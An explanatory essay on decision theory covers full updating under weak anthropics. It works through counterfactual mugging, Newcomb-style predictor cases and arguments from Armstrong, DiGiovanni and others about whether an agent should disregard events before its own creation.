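# Full updating under weak anthropics: why an agent may stop caring about what came before it

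## Possible worlds, predictors and the evidence of one's own existence

Full updating under weak anthropics is a position in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the facts. On this position, an agent conditions on everything it knows before it chooses, including that it exists. It rules out every possible world in which nobody created it, and on some further assumptions it also stops caring about anything that happened before its creation. This matters in practice mainly when there is a predictor, a being that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast. Events that the agent cannot cause can then depend on how it would choose.

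The topic combines anthropic reasoning with a dispute about whether an agent should act on the probabilities it holds when it chooses or on those it started with. An anthropic problem is a decision or inference in which the agent's existence, the number of its copies or its place among them is uncertain or depends on the facts in question. A copy here means anyone in exactly the agent's situation, with the same memories and observations. Much of the work appeared on LessWrong, an online forum, rather than in journals, and its terminology varies.

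### Worlds, probabilities and policies

A possible world is a way things might be, specified in every detail that matters to the problem. DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) specifies a world by its objective contents alone. Such a description can include that somebody is writing a forum post in February 2024, but it leaves out which person is oneself. Philosophers add that fact by using "centred" worlds, in which one observer is marked as "I". Anthropic rules disagree about how to get from the first kind of description to the second.

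A prior gives each world a probability before any evidence comes in. When the evidence is an agent's own existence, the word "before" is awkward, because no agent weighed up the worlds before it existed. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, avoids this problem by taking the standpoint of an outsider who lives in none of the worlds, or who at least makes no use of the fact of existing.

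Conditioning on evidence, or updating on it, means revising the prior to take that evidence into account. The standard rule, given in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026), is to multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results so that they sum to one. Suppose someone rolls a fair die out of sight and truthfully reports that the number is even. The report was impossible in the worlds where the die shows one, three or five, so their probability falls to zero, and the probability of each of the other three rises from 1/6 to 1/3.

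Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If utility is proportional to money, a ticket that pays $12 when a fair die lands on six is worth $2 before the roll. It is worth $4 if the agent learns that the roll was even, and nothing if the agent learns that it was odd.

A policy specifies what an agent does in each situation it might face. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates why policies can matter more than single acts. Someone flips a coin, shows the agent the result and lets it choose $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently on seeing the other side. An agent that chooses separately for each side may take $10 if it expects that it would also choose $10 on the other side. An agent that compares whole policies takes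 $20 on both sides.

Fallenstein (2014), in *SUDT*, builds a small formal model out of these parts. A world and a policy together determine an outcome, so the expected utility of a policy is a sum over worlds:

EU(policy) = Σ P(world) × U(outcome of the policy in that world)

The whole quarrel over updating concerns which P belongs in that sum.

### Existence as evidence

Suppose an agent assigns equal prior probability to three worlds, which contain zero, one and two copies of it. The agent then notices that it exists. The weak anthropic update rules out the worlds that do not contain the agent and rescales the probabilities of the rest, with no extra weight for worlds that contain more copies. The self-indication assumption (SIA) instead weights each world by the number of observers in it who could be the agent.

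| World | Copies of the agent | Prior | Weak anthropic update | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Single | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Double | 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The weak update leaves the single and double worlds at 1/3 each, and dividing by their total of 2/3 gives each a probability of 1/2. SIA multiplies the priors by 0, 1 and 2, giving 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which already sum to one.

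The weak rule is the same as one that DiGiovanni lists as the self-sampling assumption with a minimal reference class. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the principle that one should reason as if one were a random draw from some class of observers, called the reference class. If the class contains only observers with exactly the agent's evidence, the draw is certain to have that evidence in any world where it exists, so only worlds without it lose weight. If the class instead includes every observer, and nine strangers are added to the single world, a random draw has the agent's evidence one time in ten in the single world and every time in the double world. The probabilities then become 1/11 and 10/11, whereas the weak update keeps them at 1/2 and 1/2 however many strangers there are.

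"Weak anthropics" has no settled definition. The closest source for the phrase is a footnote in which DiGiovanni grants that the minimal rule does update, "in the weak sense" of ruling out worlds where nobody is in one's epistemic situation. Here it means responding to one's own existence with the weak anthropic update and nothing more. It is closely related to the weak anthropic principle, which the physicist Brandon Carter put forward in 1974. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, paraphrases that principle as saying that what we expect to observe must be compatible with our existence as observers. Carter's principle constrains what observers can find, but it does not fix how they should divide their confidence among the worlds compatible with their existence.

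The weak update and SIA are closer in more realistic cases than in the table, which stipulates that the copies exist. In those cases nothing guarantees that a world will contain anyone with precisely the agent's memories, and a world with more observers is more likely to contain such a person. Suppose one theory implies a thousand observers and another a million, and each observer has a one-in-a-billion chance of having exactly your memories. The probability that someone has your memories is then about one in a million on the first theory and one in a thousand on the second. Deleting the worlds without you therefore favours the second theory by a thousand to one, the same ratio that SIA gives.

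Neal (2006) turns this into a general method in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. A reasoner should condition on everything it remembers, down to the name of a kindergarten teacher, but only in the form "someone with these memories exists". The method is a forerunner of full updating and usually gives the same results as SIA. So the weak update is unaffected by the number of observers only among worlds where the agent's exact evidence is certain to occur, as it tends to be in this literature's thought experiments.

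None of these rules is generally accepted. The standard objection to SIA is the case of the presumptuous philosopher. Two cosmological theories fit the data equally well, but one implies ten trillion intelligent species and the other only ten. Someone who accepts SIA considers the first theory a trillion times more probable and would keep favoring it despite almost any experimental evidence. Neal thinks the case is too extreme to refute anything when the theories differ over the size of the universe. Brewer and colleagues find that Neal's own method also favors theories with more observers, and they consider this a fault. To correct it, they multiply the probability that the reasoner exists by the probability that a random draw from the population would select that reasoner. The first probability is proportional to the size of the population and the second is inversely proportional to it,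 so the number of observers cancels out.

### The counterfactual mugging

The standard case for testing how an agent should use what it has learned involves no uncertainty about the agent's existence. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines a perfectly honest predictor, Omega, who tosses a fair coin. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails.

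Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, while refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs the agent $100 and brings in nothing, because the agent would have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed the other way. Nesov has the agent hear of the game only after the coin has landed, so that it had no chance to bind itself by contract. According to LessWrong, people generally agree that an agent able to commit itself in advance should do so, and disagree only about the agent that did not.

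Omega does not have to be infallible. If it predicts correctly with probability q whatever the agent's policy, then beforehand paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × q × $10,000 and refusing is worth ½ × (1 − q) × $10,000. Paying is worth more when q exceeds 0.505, so a predictor slightly better than a coin toss is enough to create the conflict.

Under both leading theories of choice, the agent refuses to pay. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent considers only what an act causes. Paying on tails loses the agent $100 and has no influence on what Omega would have done on heads. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent considers everything the act is evidence for, caused or not, and paying is good evidence that Omega would have paid out on heads. But the agent has conditioned on tails, so the heads world now has probability zero, and evidence about what Omega would have done there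 adds nothing to expected utility.

CDT and EDT disagree about an older puzzle, Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. The agent may take an opaque box alone, or that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT judges an act by its efficacy and EDT by its auspiciousness. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, since this adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, since people who do so mostly find the million. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus, and sides with CDT and two boxes for any predictor that works from ordinary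 statistical patterns. He makes an exception for a near-perfect predictor. He argues that such a predictor could only work by simulating the agent's thoughts, and that an agent that might itself be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box.

An updateless agent pays Omega. It follows the policy with the highest expected utility under a prior that it does not revise when choosing, so it still acts on the expected gain of $4,950 after the coin has landed. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) first stated the idea. In that paper's version, the agent considers how each world it cares about would go if its decision procedure gave one answer or another. If a world never puts the agent in its present situation and does not depend on the answer in any other way, it contributes the same amount to every option, so the agent can ignore it without setting its probability to zero.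 The agent cannot ignore the heads world in the mugging, because the payout there depends on what the agent does when asked for money, even though nobody asks in that world.

In ordinary cases, therefore, the two ways of choosing agree. In Dai's example, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn of five red and five white, and before each draw the agent states the probability that the next ball is red. The best policy is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is also what an agent that updated after each draw would do. Updating and updateless agents choose differently only when a world that the evidence has excluded still depends on what the agent does.

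Timing also affects whether an agent pays in the counterfactual mugging. According to LessWrong, a CDT agent will agree to pay if it gets the offer before Omega examines it, because its agreement then causes the prediction, but it will refuse after the examination, even if the coin is still hidden. An EDT agent will agree at any point until it sees the coin. Either agent may also pay after seeing tails if it thinks it could be the simulation Omega uses to make its prediction, which is the same exception Neal makes.

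Full updating treats the agent's existence the way CDT and EDT treat the fallen coin. The agent conditions on everything it knows, including its own existence, and only then compares its options, using whichever of the two theories it favours. Under weak anthropics, updating on existence means deleting the worlds in which the agent doesn't exist and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, as in the table. DiGiovanni points out that a rule for forming beliefs and a rule for choosing are separate, and that for an agent following the updateless version of EDT it makes no difference which anthropic rule shapes its beliefs. Fallenstein draws a stronger conclusion from the same separation, that updated probabilities can be the right ones for satisfying curiosity about the world and still lead an agent to the wrong choice when it uses them to calculate expected utility.

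## How updating on existence can make the past drop out

The weak anthropic update removes the worlds in which the agent never exists. Each remaining world still has a history from before the agent's creation, so the update alone doesn't explain why that history should not affect the agent's choices. The missing explanation is easiest to see with a utility function that accounts for when things happen.

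### Splitting utility at the moment of creation

A time-indexed utility function is a sum of values for separate times. Suppose that engineers switch the agent on at time c, and let u(t) be the value of what happens at time t. Total utility then divides into B, for everything before creation, and A, for everything from creation on:

U = B + A, where B = Σ u(t) for t < c and A = Σ u(t) for t ≥ c

If the agent has to choose between paying some cost and refusing, the comparison divides in the same way:

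EU(pay) − EU(refuse) = (difference in expected B) + (difference in expected A)

The past drops out of the choice when expected B is the same whether the agent pays or refuses. This can happen however much the past mattered. A famine a century before the agent's creation may make B very low, but it makes B equally low under both options, so it cancels out when the agent compares them.

The cancelling works because utility is a sum. Suppose instead that an agent's utility were the square root of the number of units of some good that anyone ever enjoyed. One more unit would add 1 to utility if there had been none before, and about 0.05 if there had been a hundred, so the agent would need to know the history to decide how much to give up now for another unit. Even when utility is a sum, the past can still matter as evidence. An agent that doesn't care about last century's floods in themselves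 still has good reason to study them before deciding where to build a house.

For nearly all choices, the difference in expected B is zero without any special assumption, because nothing that happened before the agent's creation depended on how it would choose. This can change if engineers design the agent long before they build it, because a predictor can then read the design, forecast what the agent will do, and act on the forecast. Events from before the agent's creation then depend on its policy, even though the agent did not cause them.

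CDT and EDT calculate expected B differently. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the two calculations as follows, where D is the decision, d is one of the options and Obs is everything the agent has observed:

EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs]

CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs]

EDT treats the choice of d as further evidence. The "do" in the CDT formula stands for an outside intervention that sets the decision to d. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains such an intervention using a model in which each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes. To evaluate an option, one deletes the equation for the act, substitutes the option for the act in the other equations, and recalculates. Variables that are not causally downstream of the act keep their values.

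Sjölander's running example is the smoking lesion problem, in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also raises their risk of cancer. Learning that someone smokes raises the probability that they have the lesion, but making them smoke does not cause it. Similarly, an agent's choice can be evidence about an event before its creation but cannot affect that event. Expected B is therefore the same for every option under CDT, but can differ between options under EDT if the agent's observations leave some doubt about what happened.

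An updateless agent changes these formulas by evaluating whole policies instead of single decisions and by leaving out Obs. MacDermott and colleagues stress that both changes are necessary, since an agent that selects a policy but still conditions on its observations will generally choose as an ordinary updating agent would.

### The coin case

In both cases below, the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time regardless of the agent's policy, and a unit is a fixed amount of whatever the agent values. If the agent values people having enough to eat, a unit might be a thousand meals.

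In the coin case, a fair coin determines whether engineers build the agent. If they build it, someone asks it to give up 1 unit of what it values. If they don't, a predictor supplies 10 units of what the agent would have valued, but only if it predicts from the agent's design that the agent would have given up the 1 unit. This is a variant of *Counterfactual Mugging* in which the coin determines whether the agent exists, and the stakes are ten to one instead of a hundred to one.

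Under the prior, the two policies are worth:

Pay: ½ × (−1) + ½ × 0.99 × 10 = 4.45

Refuse: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.01 × 10 = 0.05

The 0.05 is there because the predictor occasionally makes a mistake and rewards an agent that would have refused. An updateless agent compares these two numbers and pays.

An agent that makes the weak update updates on its own existence. The probability of the world in which nobody built it falls from ½ to 0, and that of the other world rises to 1. SIA gives the same result here, because one world contains a single copy of the agent and the other contains none. Paying is now worth −1 and refusing is worth 0, so the agent refuses under either CDT or EDT, as it does in the counterfactual mugging once it has seen the coin.

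This result does not depend on the order of events. The calculation would be the same whether the predictor supplied the 10 units before the date on which the engineers would have built the agent or a century after it.

The result depends on how the predictor makes its forecast. Suppose it runs a simulation that has the same memories and observations as the agent the engineers would have built. Then somebody in the agent's exact situation exists in both worlds, so the weak update removes neither, and paying is again worth 4.45 to an EDT agent. Even a fairly small doubt is enough, because an EDT agent does better to pay if it gives the other world a probability above about 0.093. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, allows the same exception for bargains that supposedly bind agents from before they exist, because agreeing may be profitable for an agent that is unsure whether it is the simulation.

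The coin case therefore needs a predictor that can forecast the agent's choice without creating anyone in the agent's situation. If near-perfect prediction requires simulation, as Neal argues, such a predictor may not be able to reach 99 per cent accuracy. But the conflict between the prior and the updated probabilities arises at much lower accuracy, because under the prior, paying is better than refusing whenever the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time. Neal thinks present technology could predict human choices with moderate accuracy from statistical patterns.

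### The earlier-gift case

In the earlier-gift case, the agent is certain to exist because the engineers are certain to switch it on at time 10. At time 5, a predictor reads the agent's design and forecasts whether the agent will give up 1 unit at time 12. If it forecasts that the agent will, it immediately supplies 10 units, which people use up by time 9. At time 12, someone asks the agent for the unit.

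This is close to Newcomb's problem, with the gift in place of the million dollars and the unit the agent can keep in place of the thousand. The main difference is that a player in Newcomb's problem collects the money after choosing, whereas here other people ate the meals before the agent existed.

The weak update changes nothing, because the agent exists in worlds with and without the gift. For an EDT agent that has made only this update, paying is strong evidence that the predictor supplied the gift, so paying has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9, while refusing has an expected value of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. An updateless agent calculates the same values from the prior.

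A CDT agent begins with some probability p that the predictor supplied the gift. Neal quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who held that CDT must use the probability the agent gives to such background facts without supposing any particular act. Paying is worth 10p − 1 and refusing is worth 10p. Refusing is therefore worth one unit more for every value of p, even if the agent is nearly certain that the predictor supplied the gift.

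The remaining two agents in the table follow EDT, but one has read an accurate record of what happened at time 5, and the other has a utility function that gives no weight to events before a cutoff, here time 10. The second column gives the difference in expected B between paying and refusing, so the past has dropped out wherever that difference is zero.

| Agent | Difference in expected B | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Choice |
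|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless agent | 9.8 | 8.9 | 0.1 | Pays |
| EDT agent, weak update only | 9.8 | 8.9 | 0.1 | Pays |
| CDT agent | 0 | 10p − 1 | 10p | Refuses |
| EDT agent that has seen the record of time 5 | 0 | 9 with the gift, −1 without | 10 with the gift, 0 without | Refuses |
| Agent whose utility starts at time 10 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Refuses |

The first four rows match what MacDermott and colleagues report for Newcomb's problem and a variant of it. In the standard problem, the updateless versions of both theories recommend one box, as EDT does. An updateless causal agent takes one box because it considers what would follow from having a different policy, and the prediction causally depends on the policy. In the variant, Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. EDT then recommends two boxes, since the choice no longer gives the agent any evidence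 about what is inside. Reading the record of time 5 has the same effect in the earlier-gift case.

Newcomb's problem has no counterpart to the agent with the cutoff. The player receives the money after choosing, so a utility function that starts at the player's creation would count all of it.

### How much an EDT agent has to know

A problem can become contradictory if the agent sees the result of a forecast about itself. An agent that pays only when the record shows no gift would make every forecast wrong, so no predictor could be 99 per cent accurate about it. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do if it made one particular observation. When the earlier-gift case includes a record, the predictor should therefore forecast whether the agent would pay if it read that the gift was made.

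An updateless agent can use the record too. Its best policy is to pay if the record shows a gift and refuse otherwise, which is worth 0.99 × 9 = 8.91, slightly more than paying in every case. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, make the general point that an agent choosing among policies can always act as if it were conditioning on its observations, but the reverse is not always possible.

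An EDT agent may still pay even when a reliable record says that the gift was made. Suppose the record is wrong one time in a hundred, independently of the predictor's errors, and the agent reads that the gift was made. If it pays, it can be almost certain that the record is right, and paying is worth about 9. If it refuses, the record favours the gift by 99 to 1, but the refusal is equally strong evidence against it. The probability of the gift is then ½ and refusing is worth only 5, so the agent pays.

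The agent starts to refuse only when the record errs less than about once in 890 times. With these stakes, the odds that the record is right must be about nine times the odds that the predictor is right. If the predictor were infallible, no fallible record would be enough to make the agent refuse.

Neal's definition of Newcomb's problem excludes evidence such as a reliable record of the prediction. It requires that, given the participant's choice, nothing else they know should change their probability that the prediction was correct. The city they live in should make no difference, and neither should any initial inclination they notice in themselves.

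This limits what full updating can do on its own. An EDT agent that conditions on everything it knows will disregard the past only to the extent that it is sure what happened. Even if a newly created agent updates perfectly on all its evidence, it would normally know little about what a predictor did before the agent existed, and whatever it doesn't know still matters to its decisions.

### Removing worlds and removing times

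In the coin case, the 10 units are in a world that never contains the agent, while in the earlier-gift case they are in the agent's own world, before the agent existed. The weak update removes worlds but keeps every moment of the remaining ones. "I exist" is evidence about which world is actual, but when the agent is sure to be built at time 10, its existence is no evidence about what happened at time 5.

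A cutoff has the opposite limitation. An updateless agent whose utility starts at the fixed date of time 10 pays in a version of the coin case where the predictor would supply the 10 units at time 20. It counts those units because they come after the cutoff, and it still considers the world where it doesn't exist because it does not update. Paying therefore has an expected value of 4.45, compared with 0.05 for refusing. The same agent refuses in the earlier-gift case, because the gift falls before time 10 and only the loss of 1 unit counts. An EDT agent with the weak update and no cutoff refuses in the first case and pays in the second.

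To disregard both kinds of event, an agent has to combine the weak update with a separate reason to disregard its own past. It can follow a causal theory that holds the past fixed, have nearly conclusive evidence about the past, or have a utility function with a cutoff. These are easy to confuse because in ordinary life the agent's own past is settled under all three, so it makes no difference which one is responsible.

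### Cannot affect, already knows, does not value

The CDT agent refuses because it cannot affect what happened at time 5. The EDT agent with the record refuses because it already knows what happened, and the agent with the cutoff refuses because it does not value what happened. For each of them, paying is exactly one unit worse than refusing, so the case as described does not distinguish them, although small changes to it can.

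If the record is lost before the EDT agent reads it, the agent again compares 8.9 with 0.1 and pays. Losing the record makes no difference to the CDT agent or to the agent with the cutoff.

Now suppose the predictor put the 10 units into storage at time 5 and people use them at time 11. The agent with the cutoff cares about them in this case. If it follows EDT and has not looked in the store, it pays. The CDT agent still refuses, as does an EDT agent that knows whether the store was full.

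The CDT agent pays only if its choice can affect the gift. It would give up 1 unit to use a machine that sent 10 units back to time 5, but an agent whose utility starts at time 10 would not. Without such a machine, the CDT agent would pay only if the predictor made its forecast late enough for the agent to influence it. If the forecast came at time 11, with the gift to follow, a CDT agent that could bind itself at time 10 would promise to pay, just as it agrees to a counterfactual mugging offered before Omega examines it. Armstrong describes the same pattern, which he considers clunky, in a CDT agent that can rewrite itself. The agent will change itself to take one box in Newcomb problems where the predictor makes its prediction after learning of the change, but will still take both boxes where the prediction came earlier.

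The CDT agent values the meals that people ate at time 5 as much as any others, so it hopes to learn that the predictor wrongly took it for an agent that pays. The agent with the cutoff has no preference either way.

The agent refuses only if that indifference is almost total. If it gave events before time 10 a fraction w of their normal weight, the difference in expected B would be 9.8w, and an EDT agent without the record would give up the unit whenever w was above about 0.102.

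*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* uses the phrase "born into" for an agent that faces a counterfactual mugging without having had an earlier chance to commit itself. Usually this is an extra stipulation about when the agent learns of the game. In the earlier-gift case it follows from the dates, because the predictor made its forecast five units of time before the agent existed. In the coin case the agent can make promises only if the engineers build it, and by then the coin has landed.

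## The case for updating: an existing agent gains nothing from earlier deals

The main argument for updating on one's own existence relies on the fact that an agent cannot make a promise before it exists. An agent that expects to face a counterfactual mugging tomorrow benefits from binding itself today, before the coin lands. An agent whose existence depends on the coin cannot do this. Armstrong compares a bargain that would bind it anyway to insurance against never existing, and argues that such insurance always arrives too late, because anyone who could buy it already exists and has nothing left to insure.

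### Profit as the test

Armstrong argues against the idea that agents should keep to an ideal bargain among all possible sets of values, weighted by a prior that ignores which agents came to exist. The case for this bargain resembles the usual case for abandoning CDT. A CDT agent that can alter itself will do so to win the million dollars in future Newcomb problems, and Armstrong regards this instability as one of the most damning signs that CDT is wrong. But the CDT agent gains by changing itself, while an agent that already exists would gain nothing by joining the bargain.

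To separate the two cases, Armstrong imagines an agent that still chooses for profit but understands correlations in terms of functional decision theory (FDT). FDT, the subject of *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), is a close relative of updateless decision theory in which the agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different answer. This agent takes one box in every Newcomb problem, even when the prediction was made before it started to reason this way, because its choice is still correlated with the prediction.

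Suppose that this agent has never thought about the counterfactual mugging until Omega describes it and reports that the coin landed tails. If the agent had been warned, it would have turned itself into one that pays. Now the only reward for paying is in a world that it has already ruled out. Armstrong says that the agent was lucky and has no reason to undo its luck. The agent would not profit from paying, though there may be arguments for paying based on symmetry or some ideal of rationality.

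Armstrong expects any reasonable agent to commit early in life to paying in muggings it may face later. It cannot do this for a mugging that was over before its life began. In the coin case, agreeing to pay is worth −1 from the agent's first moment. Agreeing is worth 4.45 under the prior, but the agent never holds the beliefs that would give its own choice that value.

Armstrong's argument applies to the coin case but not to the earlier-gift case. The earlier gift is part of the agent's own world, so an agent still does better to pay if it takes correlations into account, values the past and has not seen the record. The argument shows that bargains with agents who never exist are unprofitable, but not that nothing before an agent's creation matters.

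### Being born with other values

In Armstrong's example, Omega tells an agent with values V that there was an even chance that someone else, with a radically different and stupid set of values V′, would have been born in its place. Armstrong asks whether the agent now has any reason to promote V′.

Suppose the V agent can give up 1 unit of what it values to produce 10 units of what V′ values, and the V′ agent could have done the same in reverse. Under the prior, a rule that whichever agent is born makes the transfer has an expected value of ½ × (−1) + ½ × 10 = 4.5 by either set of values. But for the V agent that was actually born, following the rule is worth −1.

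The two agents could have struck this deal if someone had simulated them before either was born and let them negotiate. Armstrong accepts that agreeing would have benefited the simulation. But it never benefits the agent itself, which therefore has no motive to become an agent that keeps the deal. The comparison with CDT fails here, because a CDT agent does want to change. Armstrong adds that even if some abstract principle required an ideal FDT agent to accept, humans are not ideal FDT agents, and both they and the agents they create are free to decline.

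The argument is less secure when it moves from humans to the agents they create. Engineers exist before the agent they build, so in the coin case they can choose its design before the toss. If they value the same meals as the agent, they expect at that point to get 4.45 units from a design that accepts the deal and only 0.05 from one that refuses. The argument shows that the finished agent has no reason of its own to accept, but its makers may still have a reason to build an agent that does.

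### A multiplication instead of a coin

In a variant of the mugging, Omega replaces "the coin landed tails" with "17 × 19 = 323". Most people are uncertain about the product until they take a moment to check it. An FDT agent could use that moment to commit itself to paying. Armstrong thinks it should obviously work out the product instead. He says the same applies to ordinary facts that are easy to check, including those an agent can check in its own mind, such as facts about its favourite books.

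The example is relevant to creation because the agent really was ignorant of the product for a moment. If it has no reason to keep acting from a state of ignorance it was once in, it seems to have even less reason to act from one it was never in.

But if the agent gives each answer a probability of ½ during that moment, and Omega's payment depends on what the agent would do, then committing is worth $4,950 by the same calculation as for the coin. The example is therefore weak unless Armstrong can explain why this uncertainty should not count. One possible reason is that ½ is the right probability for everyone before a fair coin is tossed, whereas the agent gives ½ to the product only because it multiplies slowly, and Omega, which chose the question, can multiply.

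People who reject updating also face a difficulty. According to *Two Types of Updatelessness*, reflective consistency forces an agent to be fully updateless, because an AI won't long keep a decision theory it would prefer to replace. But the same post describes updatelessness in its original form as hard, and perhaps impossible, to reconcile with uncertainty about logic and mathematics. An updateless agent has to ignore some of what it knows when calculating what to do, and it is unclear how much arithmetic it can ignore and still be able to calculate.

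### Why a CDT agent treats its creation as special

A CDT agent that can rewrite itself reaches a more sweeping conclusion than Armstrong's. It judges new code by what installing it would cause, and installing code cannot cause a forecast that a predictor has already made. So if the agent in the earlier-gift case rewrites itself at time 10, as soon as the engineers switch it on, it will write code that pays for forecasts made after the rewrite and refuses to pay for those made before. This holds even if the agent knows that the predictor foresaw the rewrite, because the rewrite did not cause the forecast. *Functional Decision Theory* makes the general point that, by CDT's standards, agents should stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in any Newcomb-like problem already under way.

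Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Son of CDT* describes the agent that a CDT agent rewrites itself into. In Newcomb's problem, the son takes both boxes if Omega examined only the parent, even though Omega worked out from the parent what the son would be like. The entry says that the moment when the parent produced the code has "magical significance" for the son. Any agents the son creates will give that moment the same significance, so they too will ask whether Omega's knowledge of them is an effect of that first rewrite.

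An agent without such a parent can rewrite itself no earlier than its own creation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a human example. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem bases its prediction on the player's DNA at birth, CDT recommends taking both boxes from any standpoint after the birth, because any plan the player makes comes too late to influence the prediction.

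This makes creation special without relying on the weak update or a cutoff in the agent's values. It covers the earlier-gift case, which Armstrong's argument leaves out, but depends on CDT's treatment of predictions, which Armstrong rejects. *Functional Decision Theory* also counts the pattern against CDT. CDT deserves some credit for exposing its flaws by recommending its replacement as soon as possible, but this does not make it a strong candidate for the correct account of rational choice.

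Ignoring early predictions can also hurt the agent later. In a blackmail problem from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the researcher and a wealthy artificial agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if nearly sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays because $100 million is less than $150 million, and the researcher can foresee this. An agent sure to refuse would not have faced the threat.

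If the researcher bases the forecast on the agent's original source code, a CDT agent cannot escape by rewriting itself after it starts running, because it thinks the rewrite has no effect on that forecast. An EDT agent that has not yet learned whether the researcher will attack would commit to refusing, since the commitment is good evidence that the researcher expects a refusal. The profit motive therefore does not always justify ignoring what happened before an agent's creation, because predictions made then may still determine what happens to it afterwards.

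### Standpoints that nobody occupied

The economist Robin Hanson took a similar view in an online exchange with Wei Dai about the Great Filter, the hypothetical obstacle that stops nearly all lifeless matter from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. Hanson had said it was bad news to learn that the filter probably lies ahead of humanity. Dai replied that universes with a late filter contain more life, so anyone choosing between universes from the outside should prefer them.

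Dai supported this with a case in which a predictor hid a doomsday device in the solar system a million years ago and tossed a coin. If the coin landed tails, the predictor did nothing. If it landed heads, the predictor forecast whether a certain person would press a button today. If it forecast a press, it set the device to destroy the Earth just afterward, and otherwise it destroyed the Earth at once. Under the prior, a policy of pressing gains a million years of life if the coin lands heads. But the person at the button knows that the early destruction did not happen. If the predictor is infallible and this person refuses, the coin must have landed tails and everyone is safe, whereas pressing brings an even chance of destruction.

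Hanson answered that what he might have wanted to commit to before the universe began had little bearing on what he should now call bad news. He was looking for information that would help him and his descendants, given what he already knew about them. This only weakly supports refusing to press the button, because Hanson was discussing which news to welcome rather than which act to choose. Someone could consistently be sorry to learn of a late filter and still press the button. Hanson also said that his values were less than universal, which suggests that part of the disagreement was about whose lives count.

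DiGiovanni gives the argument that Hanson's remark leaves out. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* answers the objection that some updating agents will accept a set of bets that together lose money however a coin lands. If the agent can choose a policy before the first bet, it will commit to avoiding the loss. If it can't, then by the time of the last bet it can only accept or refuse that one bet. EDT tells it to take the best available act, and it cannot act on a commitment it never made. The combined loss therefore does not show that any of this agent's decisions was mistaken, because it never had the chance to choose a policy for all the bets.

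A critic might demand that an agent act the same way whether or not it had an earlier chance to commit itself. DiGiovanni sees no inconsistency in following a policy when bound by it and otherwise doing what now seems best. A more basic demand is that choices be the best ones under some prior. DiGiovanni sees no reason to accept this, because the world where the coin landed the other way does not exist, but he concedes that he cannot call someone wrong for accepting it as a first principle.

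The reply is stronger for creation than for betting. A gambler who suffers a sure loss existed before the first bet and could in principle have received an offer to commit. In the coin case, nobody could have made the agent such an offer before the toss, because the agent did not yet exist.

A similar argument applies to belief. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a traveller who came by a mountain path rather than by sea and is about to receive new evidence that would be the same on either route. Even if a coin toss decided the route, the traveller should plan to remain confident of having come by the mountains, because this plan has the highest expected accuracy given what the traveller now knows. The same plan would give someone who had come by sea badly mistaken beliefs, but the traveller knows they did not come that way.

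Schwarz's traveller makes the plan after learning which route the coin selected. Someone who planned before the toss and expected the same evidence either way would do better to aim for a confidence of about ½. So the parallel makes it more plausible that mistakes don't matter in a situation the agent knows isn't actual, but someone who thinks agents should plan from the standpoint they had before the toss will reject the parallel for the same reason they reject updating.

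### When the agent can still profit

Armstrong allows for three situations in which an agent may benefit from honouring a deal from before its creation. The most troublesome is the one in the coin case discussed earlier, where the agent may be a simulation run before the real agent exists. Uncertainty about this can lead even a CDT agent to pay.

Cooper and colleagues work this out for Newcomb's problem. If a CDT agent thinks it equally likely that it is the predictor's simulation or the real player, taking one box is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both, because in the simulation its choice causes the predictor to fill the box. With these stakes, taking one box is better as long as the agent thinks the probability that it is the simulation is above about one in a thousand.

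In the earlier-gift case, a CDT agent that assigns probability ½ to being a simulation at time 5 also pays. If it is the simulation, agreeing raises the chance of the gift from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, which is worth 9.8 units. If it is the real agent, agreeing costs 1 unit. The expected gain from agreeing is therefore ½ × 9.8 − ½ × 1 = 4.4 units.

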